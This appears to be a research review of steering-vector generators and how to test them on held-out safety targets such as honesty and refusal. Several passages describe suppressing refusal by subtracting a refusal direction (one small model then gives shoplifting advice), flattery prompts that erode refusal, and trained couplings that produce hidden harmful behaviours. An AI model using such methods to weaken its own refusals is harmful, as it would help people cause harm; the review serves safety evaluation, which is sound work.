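1. Clark writes 800 pairs of prompts that are identical except that one tells the model it is honest and the other that it is dishonest. Each prompt stops before the model replies.
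2. For each pair, the difference d between the two activations at the last token shows how the model represents the contrast.
3. Training adjusts the adapter so that α = +1 and α = −1 shift this difference in opposite directions along d.
4. Penalties keep the model's next-word probabilities close to their original values and its preferences in the right order, so that the text stays coherent.

The adapter changes a weight matrix through its singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of input-output patterns of different strengths. If U, S and V hold the output patterns, strengths and input patterns of the strongest part, the adapted matrix is

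W(α) = U(S + α·ΔS)R(α)Vᵀ + W_rest.

Training fits the changes in strength, ΔS, and the rotation R(α) of the input patterns. The loss does not determine which sign of α corresponds to "honest", so Clark chooses the sign afterward using a small validation set.

This method falls between fitting and zero-shot generation. It produces an adapter from two words, but each new value needs its own training run of about an hour on one GPU. Such an adapter would be a natural comparison for a generator when the target has no collected examples.

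#### What the adapter changed

Clark tested it on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas from the existing DailyDilemmas benchmark. Each dilemma proposes an action, the model answers yes or no, and labels mark which values the action supports or opposes. Clark added 40 control questions about math and arbitrary preferences, such as a favorite color, whose answers honesty should not affect. The table gives results for Gemma-3-1B.

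| Method | Steering F1 | Honesty answers flipped | Flipped the wrong way | Control answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's adapter | 31.2 | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% |
| Prompt written by a language model | 13.0 | – | – | – |
| Simple prompt ("You are honest") | 4.5 | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Constant steering vector | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Steering F1, Clark's own measure, combines recall and precision, both based on net correct flips (correct flips minus wrong ones). Recall is net correct flips as a share of the honesty questions, and precision is net correct flips as a share of net correct flips plus control flips. The adapter clearly beats both prompts on Steering F1. But it flipped a larger share of control answers than of honesty answers. Its precision, computed from the raw rates, is below 0.4, so much of its effect was unrelated to honesty.

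A second model shows the same pattern. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, Clark reports the log of the odds that the model favors the labeled answer:

| Questions | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Arbitrary preferences | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Math | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Varying α across its full range changed the honesty score by 0.8, but it also changed the math score by 1.0 and the preference score by 1.6, so the intervention did not act on honesty alone. The adapter did move honesty in the intended direction at both ends of the range. Prompting lowered this model's honesty score from 0.3 to −0.4 whether it was told to be honest or dishonest.

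The constant vector's zeros are limited evidence because the vector flipped no answers, even on control questions, and so may have been too weak for a fair test. Clark's comparison with LoRA is more informative for generators such as Text-to-LoRA. In a set of runs on Gemma-3-1B, replacing the special adapter with an ordinary LoRA cut F1 from 21.4 to 1.0. The form of the intervention evidently matters, although a LoRA might do better with its own training procedure, since Clark designed this one around the special adapter.

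Results also depended heavily on the model and the random seed. With default settings, F1 was 38.7 for the smallest Gemma model and 5.5 for the 4-billion-parameter one. A search over settings raised F1 to 43.9 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, while Llama-3.1-8B never got above 9.4. Clark reports that safety-focused training after pretraining made models harder to steer in this way. Results from a generator trained for one model could therefore be misleading about how steerable honesty is in another.

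#### When honesty conflicts with other values

In 145 of the test items, honesty conflicts with another value. The competing value is most often self-interest (52 items), followed by patience (27) and loyalty (18). Clark argues that an unsteered model that picks the less honest action in these cases is prioritizing the competing value, which is different from being dishonest.

The distinction also applies to the steered model. Suppose a user asks whether a white lie to avoid blame is acceptable. A model that answers "no" favors honest actions but could still lie to the user about something else, while a model that judges the lie acceptable and accurately reports that judgment is being honest. Clark's benchmark measures how much weight a model gives honesty when it judges what people should do, whereas a developer who writes "answer honestly" usually cares about the model's own statements.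 A generator could succeed at one and fail at the other. The description also does not specify how much loyalty or kindness the model should give up for honesty.

### Honesty, accuracy and a single direction

The MASK benchmark does test the model's own statements, and it checks them against the model's beliefs instead of the facts. This distinction matters when a tester compares interventions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Under pressure, it states its belief half the time and otherwise says something false, so it makes 30 true statements.

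| Intervention | Answers known | Belief stated | True statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Better recall | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| More honesty | 60 | 67% | 40 |

The two interventions would score equally on a truthfulness quiz, but only the second would score as more honest on MASK. One of Raj's results is ambiguous in the same way. Vectors fitted to hallucination moved answers on TruthfulQA in the intended direction in seven of eight conditions, but the models may have become more willing to say what they believed, or they may only have recognized more false answers.

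Many generators output a single vector for all prompts, so it also matters whether one direction works across settings. Raj's hallucination vectors carried over to TruthfulQA's two-choice questions but lost their ordering in free writing. Raj's sycophancy vectors built from questions about natural language processing partly carried over to questions about politics, and vice versa. Fourteen of 16 conditions moved in the right direction, nine of them clearly. Where the original effect was clear, the typical vector kept a little under half of it in the new domain.

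*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that each behavior has one correct direction. Braun wrote the training prompts for 36 behaviors in seven ways, for example with or without an instruction and with or without worked examples. The vectors for the same behavior pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. An honesty vector that works on quiz questions might therefore be one of several, and its success there is limited evidence that it will work when the model writes a long report.

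### From sycophancy to refusal

If safety behaviors shared a mechanism, a generator trained on some of them might handle the others. Sycophancy and harmful compliance could plausibly share one, since both can involve giving users what they want. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this link in three Qwen3.5 base models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

The researchers first collected sycophantic and independent answers to the same prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature that differed most between them. They then fine-tuned each model on sycophantic replies while adding that feature's direction to its activations. The added vector produces some of the sycophancy in the training replies, so fine-tuning builds less of it into the weights. When the researchers removed the vector after training, the models were less sycophantic than models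 fine-tuned on the same replies without it.

This worked well for sycophancy but did little for refusal. In the 35B model, sycophancy fell by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while refusal of 296 plainly harmful requests rose by 1.7 points. In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusal fell by 7.1. Reversing the added vector made all three models more sycophantic but hardly changed refusal. Random features could match the gains in refusal, so those gains may have had nothing to do with sycophancy.

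The lack of transfer is striking because one of the seven kinds of prompt used to find the feature contrasted complying with a harmful request and declining it.

The results were different when the researchers added to each harmful request a sentence that praised the model, expressed trust or disappointment, and urged it to comply. Ordinary sycophantic fine-tuning had reduced refusal of these requests by 7.8 points in the 2B model, 25.3 in the 9B model and 27.7 in the 35B model. Selected versions trained with the added vector refused 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points more often than the ordinary fine-tuned models. Reducing sycophancy therefore seems to protect refusal when flattery is part of the attack. In the two larger models, the gain only recovered refusals lost to the sycophantic training. The 2B model refused 9.8 points more often than it had originally, but with a revised training recipe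 that Wang, Zou and Wu describe as exploratory.

Raj measured transfer more broadly by steering each of the seven behaviors and recording the effect on the other six. Across 1,176 measurements, vectors that pointed in more similar directions tended to have effects with the same sign, but the rank correlation was only 0.290. Similarity was almost uncorrelated with the size of the effect (0.042). A developer therefore could not tell from fitted vectors for sycophancy and refusal how much steering one behavior would change the other.

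These results bear on the ladder of held-out tests, which counts honesty as part of a trained family if the generator was trained on other safety behaviors. "Safety" groups behaviors by why people care about them, and a language model may not represent them together. Training a generator on sycophancy may help it with refusal no more than training it on writing styles, except perhaps when users pressure the model.

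### Variation between prompts

Average effects can also hide prompts on which steering backfires. Tan, Chanin and colleagues first measured this systematically in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using 40 datasets and two older models. For each two-choice question, they plotted the logit of the answer that shows the behavior, minus the logit of the other answer, against the vector's strength. Steerability is the slope of the fitted line.

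Steerability varied widely within every dataset. For several behaviors, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. If half the questions have a slope of 2 and the other half a slope of −1, the average is 0.5, and the vector would look successful if only the average were reported. For a safety target, the questions with negative slopes may be the ones that matter most.

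Some of this variation came from the answer format. The vectors often worked better when the intended answer was labeled with a particular letter, or was "Yes" instead of "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these options when they built the vectors. Which option worked better differed between datasets. A generator trained to reproduce such vectors could learn these format biases along with the behavior.

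They also added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Average steerability before and after this change had a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama-2-7B and 0.694 in Qwen-1.5-14B, so a vector that worked under one prompt usually worked under another. Vectors transferred best between prompts that produced similar behavior in the unsteered model. This is a problem for safety, because developers most want an intervention to work when the model's ordinary behavior changes for the worse.

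Steerability was also correlated across the two models (rank correlation 0.769), which suggests that it depends more on the behavior and its examples than on the model. Clark's results for honesty are an exception, because they differed greatly between Gemma and Llama.

### Predicting which concepts steer

Braun traced the differences between behaviors to two properties of the examples in Llama-2-7B. One is agreement. Each pair of examples gives its own difference vector, and steering works better when these point in similar directions. If they scatter, their average represents few of them well. The other is separation along the steering direction, measured by

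d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2),

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of examples with and without the behavior, and s₊² and s₋² are the variances. With averages of 3 and 1, d′ is 2 if both variances are 1, and only 0.5 if both are 16. Higher agreement and higher d′ both predicted stronger and more reliable steering across the 36 behaviors.

These measures need examples, which a description doesn't supply. A tester who has examples of honesty can still compute the measures before blaming a generator for failing. If the difference vectors scatter, the failure may come from using a constant vector.

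*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports a much more precise predictor for simpler concepts. The predictor applies the model's final output step to activations at an earlier layer and counts how often the correct next word already ranks first. Steering pushes the output toward certain words, so it should succeed where the activations already line up with those words. Across 24 pairs of words, such as "Europe" and "Asia", the predictor's peak value had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with steering success in five models.

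These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because many concepts had a value near zero and hardly steered. Among concepts above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 or higher in three models but only about 0.5 in the other two. None of the 24 concepts is a safety behavior. The closest, "dangerous" versus "safe", had a value of zero in Gemma-2-2B and did not steer, but predicting a word is very different from refusing a dangerous request.

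Billa tested refusal in a separate demonstration on a model with 1 billion parameters, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. Refusal has no single correct next word, so Billa measured how well each layer separated the two kinds of prompt. Across the layers tested, that separation had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the effect of steering. Subtracting the refusal direction at layer 13 of 16 made the model give advice on shoplifting, while subtracting it at the first layer changed nothing. The demonstration shows where to steer refusal in one small model, but not whether the method would distinguish a steerable safety target from an unsteerable one.

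The best layer may differ between topics and safety behaviors. Billa could steer factual concepts only in late layers, around layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B. Raj steered seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy, most effectively about a third to halfway through the Llama and Mistral models, and about two-thirds of the way through Qwen. HyperSteer adds its vector at layer 20 for every description. A layer that works well for topics could work poorly for refusal, but no experiment has compared the two in the same model with the same method.

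A third predictor works only once steering has begun. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered replies for 150 concepts, and a judge model labeled each one as too weakly steered, successful or too strongly steered. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the difference between activations with and without the steering vector over the first few tokens.

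The classifier's F1 score for difference-of-means vectors, averaged over the three labels, was about 0.8 on familiar concepts with new prompts and about 0.72 on 30 new concepts. Excessive steering was easy to recognize, but the classifier mislabeled 20–37% of the successes as steering that was too weak. Outcomes were harder to predict for vectors built with a trained classifier, with F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.69 on new concepts.

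Abstract concepts were no harder to steer than concrete ones in these data. Averaged over all strengths, vectors for personas, topics and overall framing succeeded 13–27% of the time, compared with 7–15% for formats and surface features. This is mildly encouraging for honesty, which is also abstract, but neither honesty nor refusal is among the 150 concepts. The closest are features such as an explicit warning or a disclaimer about uncertainty, which the judge can find in the reply itself.

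Of these predictors, only the one from Fan and colleagues could assess a generated vector for honesty without examples of honesty, because it needs only the vector and the start of a steered reply. Before trusting its predictions, its developers would have to add replies labeled for honesty by comparing the model's statements with its beliefs.

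## Side effects on behaviors that were not targeted

A generator's intervention could make a model more honest but also less accurate or more likely to answer harmful requests. If a test measured only honesty, the intervention would appear successful. Clark's adapter had a similar side effect, as it flipped a larger share of control answers than of honesty answers.

Nearly all measurements of these side effects come from fitted interventions, where side effects were common and often differed between models. Steering toward unrelated targets barely weakened refusal on average, with one notable exception.

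### How one vector changes several behaviors

To first order, adding a vector v to the activations changes the score for a behavior b by k_b·v, where k_b is the gradient of that score. The score stays the same only if v is perpendicular to k_b. Suppose the gradients for honesty and politeness have length 1 and a cosine similarity of −0.6. Adding the honesty gradient to the activations then raises the honesty score by 1 and lowers the politeness score by 0.6.

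Subtracting the vector's component along the politeness gradient removes the side effect, but it also cuts the honesty gain to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 of its original value. Restoring the full gain requires a vector 25% longer than the original. Protecting a second behavior can reduce the gain further, and the description "answer honestly" doesn't specify which behaviors to protect.

Generated vectors may have larger side effects than fitted ones. Castillo and colleagues' generated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.41 to the fitted vectors, so they pointed mostly in other directions. Fluency fell only slightly in that experiment, but the researchers did not measure refusal or honesty. Training a generator only on replies to ordinary instructions also does not directly penalize directions that weaken refusal.

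### Steering one safety behavior and measuring the rest

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety. They used five methods to fit vectors in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The five targets were suppressing refusal, reducing two kinds of bias, and reducing two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a text in the prompt and making unsupported claims about the world).

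They call the total side effect entanglement and compute it over the n datasets outside the target:

√[(1/n) · Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²].

If three datasets don't change and a fourth changes by 20 points, entanglement is 10, twice the average change. Squaring also prevents gains and losses from cancelling out, so entanglement includes improvements. But harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared total, excluding political views, for which neither direction counts as harmful.

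The table gives entanglement in percentage points, combined across methods and models and again without political views.

| Behavior measured | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Normative judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
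| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Social behaviors include sycophancy, favoring a brand, claiming human-like traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Normative judgment covers everyday moral dilemmas and, outside this table, political views. In these two groups, entanglement exceeded 10% on Llama and reached about 5% on the other models. The largest single declines were 76% for a social behavior and 26% for moral judgment. Reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who checked only a reasoning benchmark would miss most of the damage.

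Epistemic integrity, the group closest to honesty, tests whether a model prefers a true statement to a common misconception and whether it preserves a user's opinion when rephrasing it. Suppressing refusal changed these scores by 6.6 points, but harmful changes made up only 30% of the total squared change. Weakening one safety behavior therefore often improved scores related to another.

The averages probably understate the side effects of an effective intervention. Three of the five methods barely suppressed refusal with the default settings, and a vector that hardly changes its target will often change little else. But a method that fails on its target can still have side effects. On Gemma, four of the five methods made hallucination worse on average and also changed other behaviors.

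Some side effects depended on the model. Vectors meant to stop a model from contradicting its source text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the hallucination experiments, political shifts ranged from 28% left to 25% right. Suppressing refusal made Llama much worse on explicit bias and moral judgment but barely affected Qwen on either.

Steering a model toward one good behavior can also make others worse, contrary to what a developer would predict by assuming that good behaviors improve together. In a further experiment, Siu and colleagues steered models toward better moral judgment, which improved by up to 21.2% in Llama. Two of the methods also made Llama more biased and more likely to make unsupported claims, but less likely to contradict its source text.

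Results were more consistent within the Qwen family, where suppressing refusal affected social behaviors most at all three model sizes (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters). These scores are rougher than the others because they depend on a judge model whose agreement with people was only moderately high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). The replies were also limited to 64 tokens, which leaves little room for problems that develop over a long answer.

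### Refusal as a side effect

Before steering, the models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. The vectors aimed at hallucination and bias changed the refusal rate by less than one percentage point on average. Llama was an exception. When the experimenters steered it against contradicting its source text, using a conditional method designed to limit side effects, it complied with some requests it had previously refused. It also became much more biased and did worse on moral judgment.

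Only one safety evaluation of a generator has directly tested refusal. Jafari and colleagues tested MetaSteer on 100 harmful behaviors from an established benchmark, using descriptions that called for harmful content, and concluded that it can weaken refusal in some contexts. This shows that someone who controls the description might misuse the system. It does not show whether a harmless description, such as "respond in French", would also weaken refusal. Testing that would require pairing harmless descriptions with harmful requests.

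MetaSteer had little effect on general knowledge. Across the six main models, attaching the adapter lowered scores by at most 0.55 percentage points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 0.37 on TruthfulQA. The published procedure mentions no steering description, so the adapter was probably tested without one. These results don't show how accuracy changes when the adapter is steered toward honesty.

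When steering on AxBench, MetaSteer followed the user's instruction less well than prompting did on five of the six models, by 0.03 to 0.30 on a scale of 0 to 2. Its replies were more fluent on all six, so poor fluency does not explain the lower instruction scores.

### Behaviors that training has linked

Some side effects occur because a model has learned that certain behaviors go together. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created such links deliberately. They invented a character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. They trained models on 1,000 documents about Ducky, mixed with ordinary web text, and then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples that showed only the rubber-duck style.

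The fine-tuned models began urging users to let their friendships fade. Across three invented characters and two models, the behavior missing from the fine-tuning examples appeared in 23% to 93% of replies to questions designed to reveal it. Neither training on the documents alone nor fine-tuning without them produced the behavior. Another character linked an interest in quantum mechanics to a wish to conquer humanity.

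The links were fairly specific. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models on similar behaviors the documents did not mention, such as an interest in chemistry rather than quantum mechanics, the linked behavior appeared in at most 10% of replies. A tester who tried a few similar descriptions could easily miss such a link.

The model also chained links together. With added documents about a second character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of replies. No document mentioned both the style and whisky, so a search for both would not have found the cause.

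Steering produced the same effect without fine-tuning. The experimenters fitted a vector to each character's harmless behavior and added it to a model that had been given the documents. At the best layer and strength, the linked behavior appeared in 60%, 90% and 70% of answers for the three characters. The vectors did not produce the linked behavior in a model that had not been given the documents.

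The side effect may occur because the vectors for the two behaviors overlap. Hahm and colleagues removed this overlap from the steering vector at each layer they tested, using the same projection that removes a refusal direction from an activation. The linked behavior still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers, although the most effective layers and strengths changed. Later layers may recreate the linked behavior from the harmless one, but the experiment did not establish the mechanism.

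These rates are the highest across many layers and strengths, and the effect appeared only in limited ranges of both. The links were also artificial, but Hahm and colleagues cite natural examples, including a finding that training a model to respond more warmly can make it more sycophantic.

Even a generator that reproduced the fitted rubber-duck vector exactly, and so had a transfer ratio of 1, would also reproduce the vector's effect on friendships. Prompting would not avoid this problem, because asking for the harmless behavior in the prompt produced the linked one in 45% to 56% of replies.

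### Strength and text quality

Side effects also grow with the strength of the intervention. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) used fitted vectors to control the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries. It tested 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on chats, news articles and scientific papers.

In the smallest Llama model, a vector for positive sentiment raised the average sentiment score of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2. But text quality fell considerably at strengths above 2. The model first invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events not in the article. At still higher strengths, it repeated words associated with the target.

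Vectors for sentiment caused more invented facts than vectors for readability, probably because sentiment depends more on what a text says. Toxicity was the most damaging target. The models' safety training counteracted the steering, and steering strong enough to overcome it often reduced the text to repeated toxic words. Strong steering did less damage in larger models.

Braun and colleagues did not test honesty, but if strong steering makes a model invent facts that suit the target, an honesty vector could plausibly make it confess to mistakes it never made or express doubts it does not have. The model would then sound more honest but be less accurate. The risk is greater for a generator whose vectors point only partly in the right direction, because they must be applied more strongly to have the same effect.

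The summaries also provide some evidence against widespread side effects. Steering one of the four properties generally did not change the others, except that toxicity vectors also made summaries more negative. Side effects can occur in only one direction. In the 32-billion-parameter model where toxicity vectors affected sentiment, sentiment vectors did not noticeably change toxicity.

### Limiting side effects

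The simplest safeguard is to reject interventions that change the model too much on ordinary prompts. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and strength that moved the model's next-word probabilities on harmless instructions by more than 0.1, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p(word) · log[p(word) / q(word)],

where p and q are the probabilities with and without steering. If two words are equally likely, changing one from 50% to about 71% gives a divergence of roughly 0.1.

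Removing this filter often more than doubled entanglement for the refusal and hallucination targets. But the filter excluded some of the strongest interventions. It lowered Llama's best validation score for avoiding contradictions of a source text from 65.5% to 49.3%, and no vector passed it for one method of suppressing refusal in Gemma.

A generator could use this filter and still be zero-shot, because the filter needs ordinary prompts but no examples of the target. However, the filter checks only the next word after harmless instructions, so an intervention could pass and still change how the model responds to harmful requests or finishes a long reply.

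Conditional steering applies the vector only to prompts that resemble those it is meant for. Siu and colleagues compared each prompt's activations with a reference vector and steered only if the similarity was on the right side of a threshold. For suppressing refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, with entanglement close to that of filtered steering. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added minor entanglement, although it produced the loss of refusal in Llama.

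Conditional steering worked less well for bias because prompts about bias resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so the system often steered when it should not have. Harmful requests were easier to detect, with F1 scores of 0.89 to nearly 1 across methods and models, compared with 0.70 to 0.95 for prompts that test unsupported claims. Conditional steering therefore suits refusal better than honesty, since a dishonest answer can follow almost any question. The threshold also came from example prompts for the target, so a zero-shot generator would have to produce both the vector and the condition from the target's description.

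Braun and colleagues instead decided at every token whether to steer, leaving the activation alone if it was already further toward the target than the average positive training example. In one Gemma model, this reduced the damage to text quality, but whether it also weakened control depended on the target. Relative to constant steering at strength 1, the effect on the readability of summaries of scientific papers fell by 0.41 and the damage fell by 0.08. For the sentiment of chat summaries, the effect did not change and the damage fell by 0.1.

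Combining a weaker vector with a prompt gave a better tradeoff between shifting sentiment and preserving quality. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, a vector with strength 0.5 and a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as much as a vector with strength 1.5 alone. At the same strength, however, adding the prompt increased the loss of quality, so the combination helps only if the vector's strength is reduced.

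None of these safeguards targets a particular linked behavior, but Hahm and colleagues did remove the links they had created. They trained the model on 1,000 examples to make the linked behavior less likely, and later fine-tuning on the harmless behavior produced the linked one in 0% of replies for all three characters. However, they already knew which behavior to remove, whereas the developer of a generator would first have to learn which behaviors each new description brings out.

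## How to test a generator on held-out safety targets

No one has yet removed every safety behavior from a generator's training data and then tested the generator on honesty or refusal. The experiment is affordable, since Sun and colleagues trained each version of HyperSteer on a single A100 GPU. A laboratory would have to search its training data for safety behaviors, retrain the generator without them, and score the results so that refusing unsafe requests is distinguished from refusing everything, and being honest from sounding honest.

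The broadest evaluation so far covers side effects but not held-out targets. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including the generators HyperSteer and FLAS, on two Gemma models using SteerScope, a suite of 15 measures. They appear to have trained both generators on the same 500 AxBench labels they used for testing. Several of their design choices are still useful for testing held-out targets.

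### Removing safety from the training data

The laboratory should remove the whole safety family from the training set, not only the two targets it plans to test. If privacy rules remain, the generator will have trained on a target similar to "refuse harmful requests", and the result would show only generalization within a trained family.

The training set must also exclude behaviors opposite to the held-out targets. A generator trained on "flatter the user" or "make up facts" has learned a vector v whose reverse, −v, may increase honesty. For a linear generator, the span of the training vectors contains −v whenever it contains v.

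A search could proceed as follows:

1. List names for each target and its opposite. For honesty, these include candor, sincerity, admitting mistakes, lying, bluffing and flattery.
2. Turn every training description into an embedding and read the 100 descriptions nearest to each name. Embeddings often place "be honest" and "be dishonest" close together, which helps here because both must go.
3. Ask a language model whether each remaining candidate overlaps with a target. Wu and colleagues published a prompt template for finding overlapping concepts in AxBench, and a laboratory could adapt it.
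4. Search the example replies for refusals, corrections of the user and admissions of ignorance, whatever their descriptions say.
5. Delete the matches, rewrite any replies whose author had safety rules in its prompt, and retrain the generator.

To check the search itself, a colleague can hide 20 reworded safety descriptions in the data beforehand and count how many the search finds.

The laboratory should then report how far each target t is from the nearest remaining description:

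distance(t) = 1 − the highest cosine similarity between the embedding of t and that of any training description.

The report should compare this distance with that of a typical held-out AxBench label. If "answer honestly" has a distance of 0.5 and the typical label 0.1, the honesty test is clearly the harder one. The report should also print the nearest description, because an embedding measures how similar two texts are, not how similar their interventions would be.

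Two extra training runs make the result easier to interpret. The first trains a generator on the full data, including the safety descriptions. If this generator also fails on honesty, the cause is probably the design or the test, not the missing data. The second run trains a generator on data with descriptions removed at random, as many as were removed to hold out safety. If this generator does much better on honesty than the one trained without safety descriptions, the smaller training set cannot explain the difference.

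### Interventions for comparison

The laboratory then runs the generated intervention and five alternatives on the same prompts:

- no intervention, to show what the model already does;
- the description as a prompt, to show whether the generator adds anything to plain instructions;
- a fitted intervention of the same form, to supply the denominator of the transfer ratio;
- the generator's intervention for the nearest remaining training target, to detect a generator that reuses a trained behavior;
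- random interventions of equal size, to detect gains that come from disturbing the model in any direction.

In their tests of topics and styles, Fan and colleagues dropped every combination of prompt and concept that already succeeded without steering, which keeps a method's score from including what the model would have done anyway. A safety test should keep such prompts and report them separately, because an intervention may cause the model to comply with requests it previously refused.

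The strength of the prompting baseline depends on how the prompt is written. On the smaller Gemma model, Yang and colleagues raised the average concept score by 0.96 with instructions a language model wrote for each concept, and by 0.77 with a fixed template. A fair test compares the generator with both the bare description, which is all the generator receives, and a carefully written prompt, which is what a developer would use. In SteerScope, no activation method on either model had a stronger effect than the carefully written prompts without causing more side effects overall.

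Random interventions need more care than they usually get. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction changed the measured behavior by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another, so one random vector is a poor estimate of zero effect. With B random vectors, the chance of a result at least as good as the generator's is approximately

(1 + number of random vectors that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

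This value can be no lower than 0.05 with 19 random vectors, or 0.01 with 99, even if none of them matches the generator.

"Equal size" should mean an equal effect on unrelated text, since two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) scaled each random vector until it changed the model's next-word probabilities on neutral prompts about as much as the fitted vector did (a Kullback–Leibler divergence between 0.09 and 0.11). In Qwen3-14B, 320 random vectors scaled this way produced, on average, 26.5% of the effect of a vector fitted against sycophancy. Raj used the same kind of matching for seven behaviors in four other models and found random effects near zero. A laboratory therefore has to measure the random effect for its own model and target.

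Beating random vectors is also easy. Luo and colleagues found that vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the fitted one had 73% of its effect, so a generated vector can beat every random one and still point mostly in the wrong direction. A comparison with the nearest training target is therefore necessary. That comparison would have revealed that Penman's adapter was substituting a trained language for a new one.

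### Changing the description

The next checks keep the prompts fixed and change only the text that the generator receives.

| Change | Example for honesty | Result if the generator works | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Never tell users something you believe is false" | About the same gain | The generator memorized particular wordings |
| Negation | "Do not answer honestly" | No gain, or less honesty than without steering | The generator responds to the topic of the description and ignores what it requests |
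| Unrelated description | "Mention the weather" | No gain | The generator produces a helpful default whatever the description |

Paraphrases matter most for generators trained on few texts, such as Compliance2LoRA. Ten paraphrases by different people would be better than one, and the report should include the spread of scores across paraphrases.

A test with a negated refusal description is harder to interpret, because the model's safety training may counteract "do not refuse harmful requests". If the generator returns a vector, the laboratory can compute the cosine similarity between the vectors for the original and negated descriptions. A value near 1 means that the word "not" made almost no difference to the vector. The laboratory can also reverse the generated vector. When Luo and colleagues reversed their fitted vector, its effect on the score changed from +4.23 to −3.90, so the model's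 behavior could be shifted in both directions. If reversing a generated honesty vector makes the model less honest while the negated description makes it more honest, the generator has encoded the description incorrectly.

Swapping the description for an unrelated one is especially important when the generator also reads the prompt, because it can then produce an intervention from the prompt alone. Sun and colleagues found that the version of HyperSteer that reads the model's activations produces somewhat similar vectors for different descriptions, which they attribute to shared templates and language structure. This similarity is harmless if the remaining differences between the vectors determine the behavior, and the swap can test whether they do.

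### Why existing scores misjudge refusal

AxBench combines ratings of 0 to 2 for concept, instruction and fluency into a harmonic mean. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbor's house, and the steered model refuses clearly and politely. The reply deserves a 2 for the concept "refuse harmful requests" and a 2 for fluency, so its final score depends entirely on the instruction rating:

| Instruction rating | Final score |
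|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 2 |

Sun and colleagues describe the instruction rating as a measure of whether the reply follows the user's prompt. A judge that takes this literally would rate even a perfect refusal 0, the same as gibberish. However, Wu and colleagues ask the judge only whether the reply is related in topic to the instruction. By that wording, a refusal that mentions burglary could get a 2, while "I can't help with that" might get less.

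The same reply would get different scores under other judge prompts. The prompt in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives a 1 to text that comments on the instruction without answering it, while the rubric in *MAxBench* (2026) gives a 0 to output that makes no meaningful attempt at the task. A generator's measured success at refusal could therefore depend more on one sentence of the rubric than on the generator.

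A worse problem is that the standard test prompts can reward the wrong behavior. AxBench uses ordinary instructions, such as requests for recipes, which a model steered to refuse harmful requests should answer. Its answers would show no sign of refusal, so the judge should rate the concept 0, and the final score would be 0 even though the model behaved correctly. A model that refused to share a recipe could score up to 2.

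The CoSA-Score avoids the second problem because Zhang and colleagues test each safety configuration on requests that it allows, requests that it forbids and requests that it partly allows. But every refusal counts as zero, whether or not it was right. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, three very different models compare as follows:

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | CoSA-Score |
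|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with everything | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 0 | +100 | 0.5 |

The score correctly ranks the third model first, but it cannot distinguish a model that helps everyone from one that helps nobody.

### Measuring refusal and honesty separately

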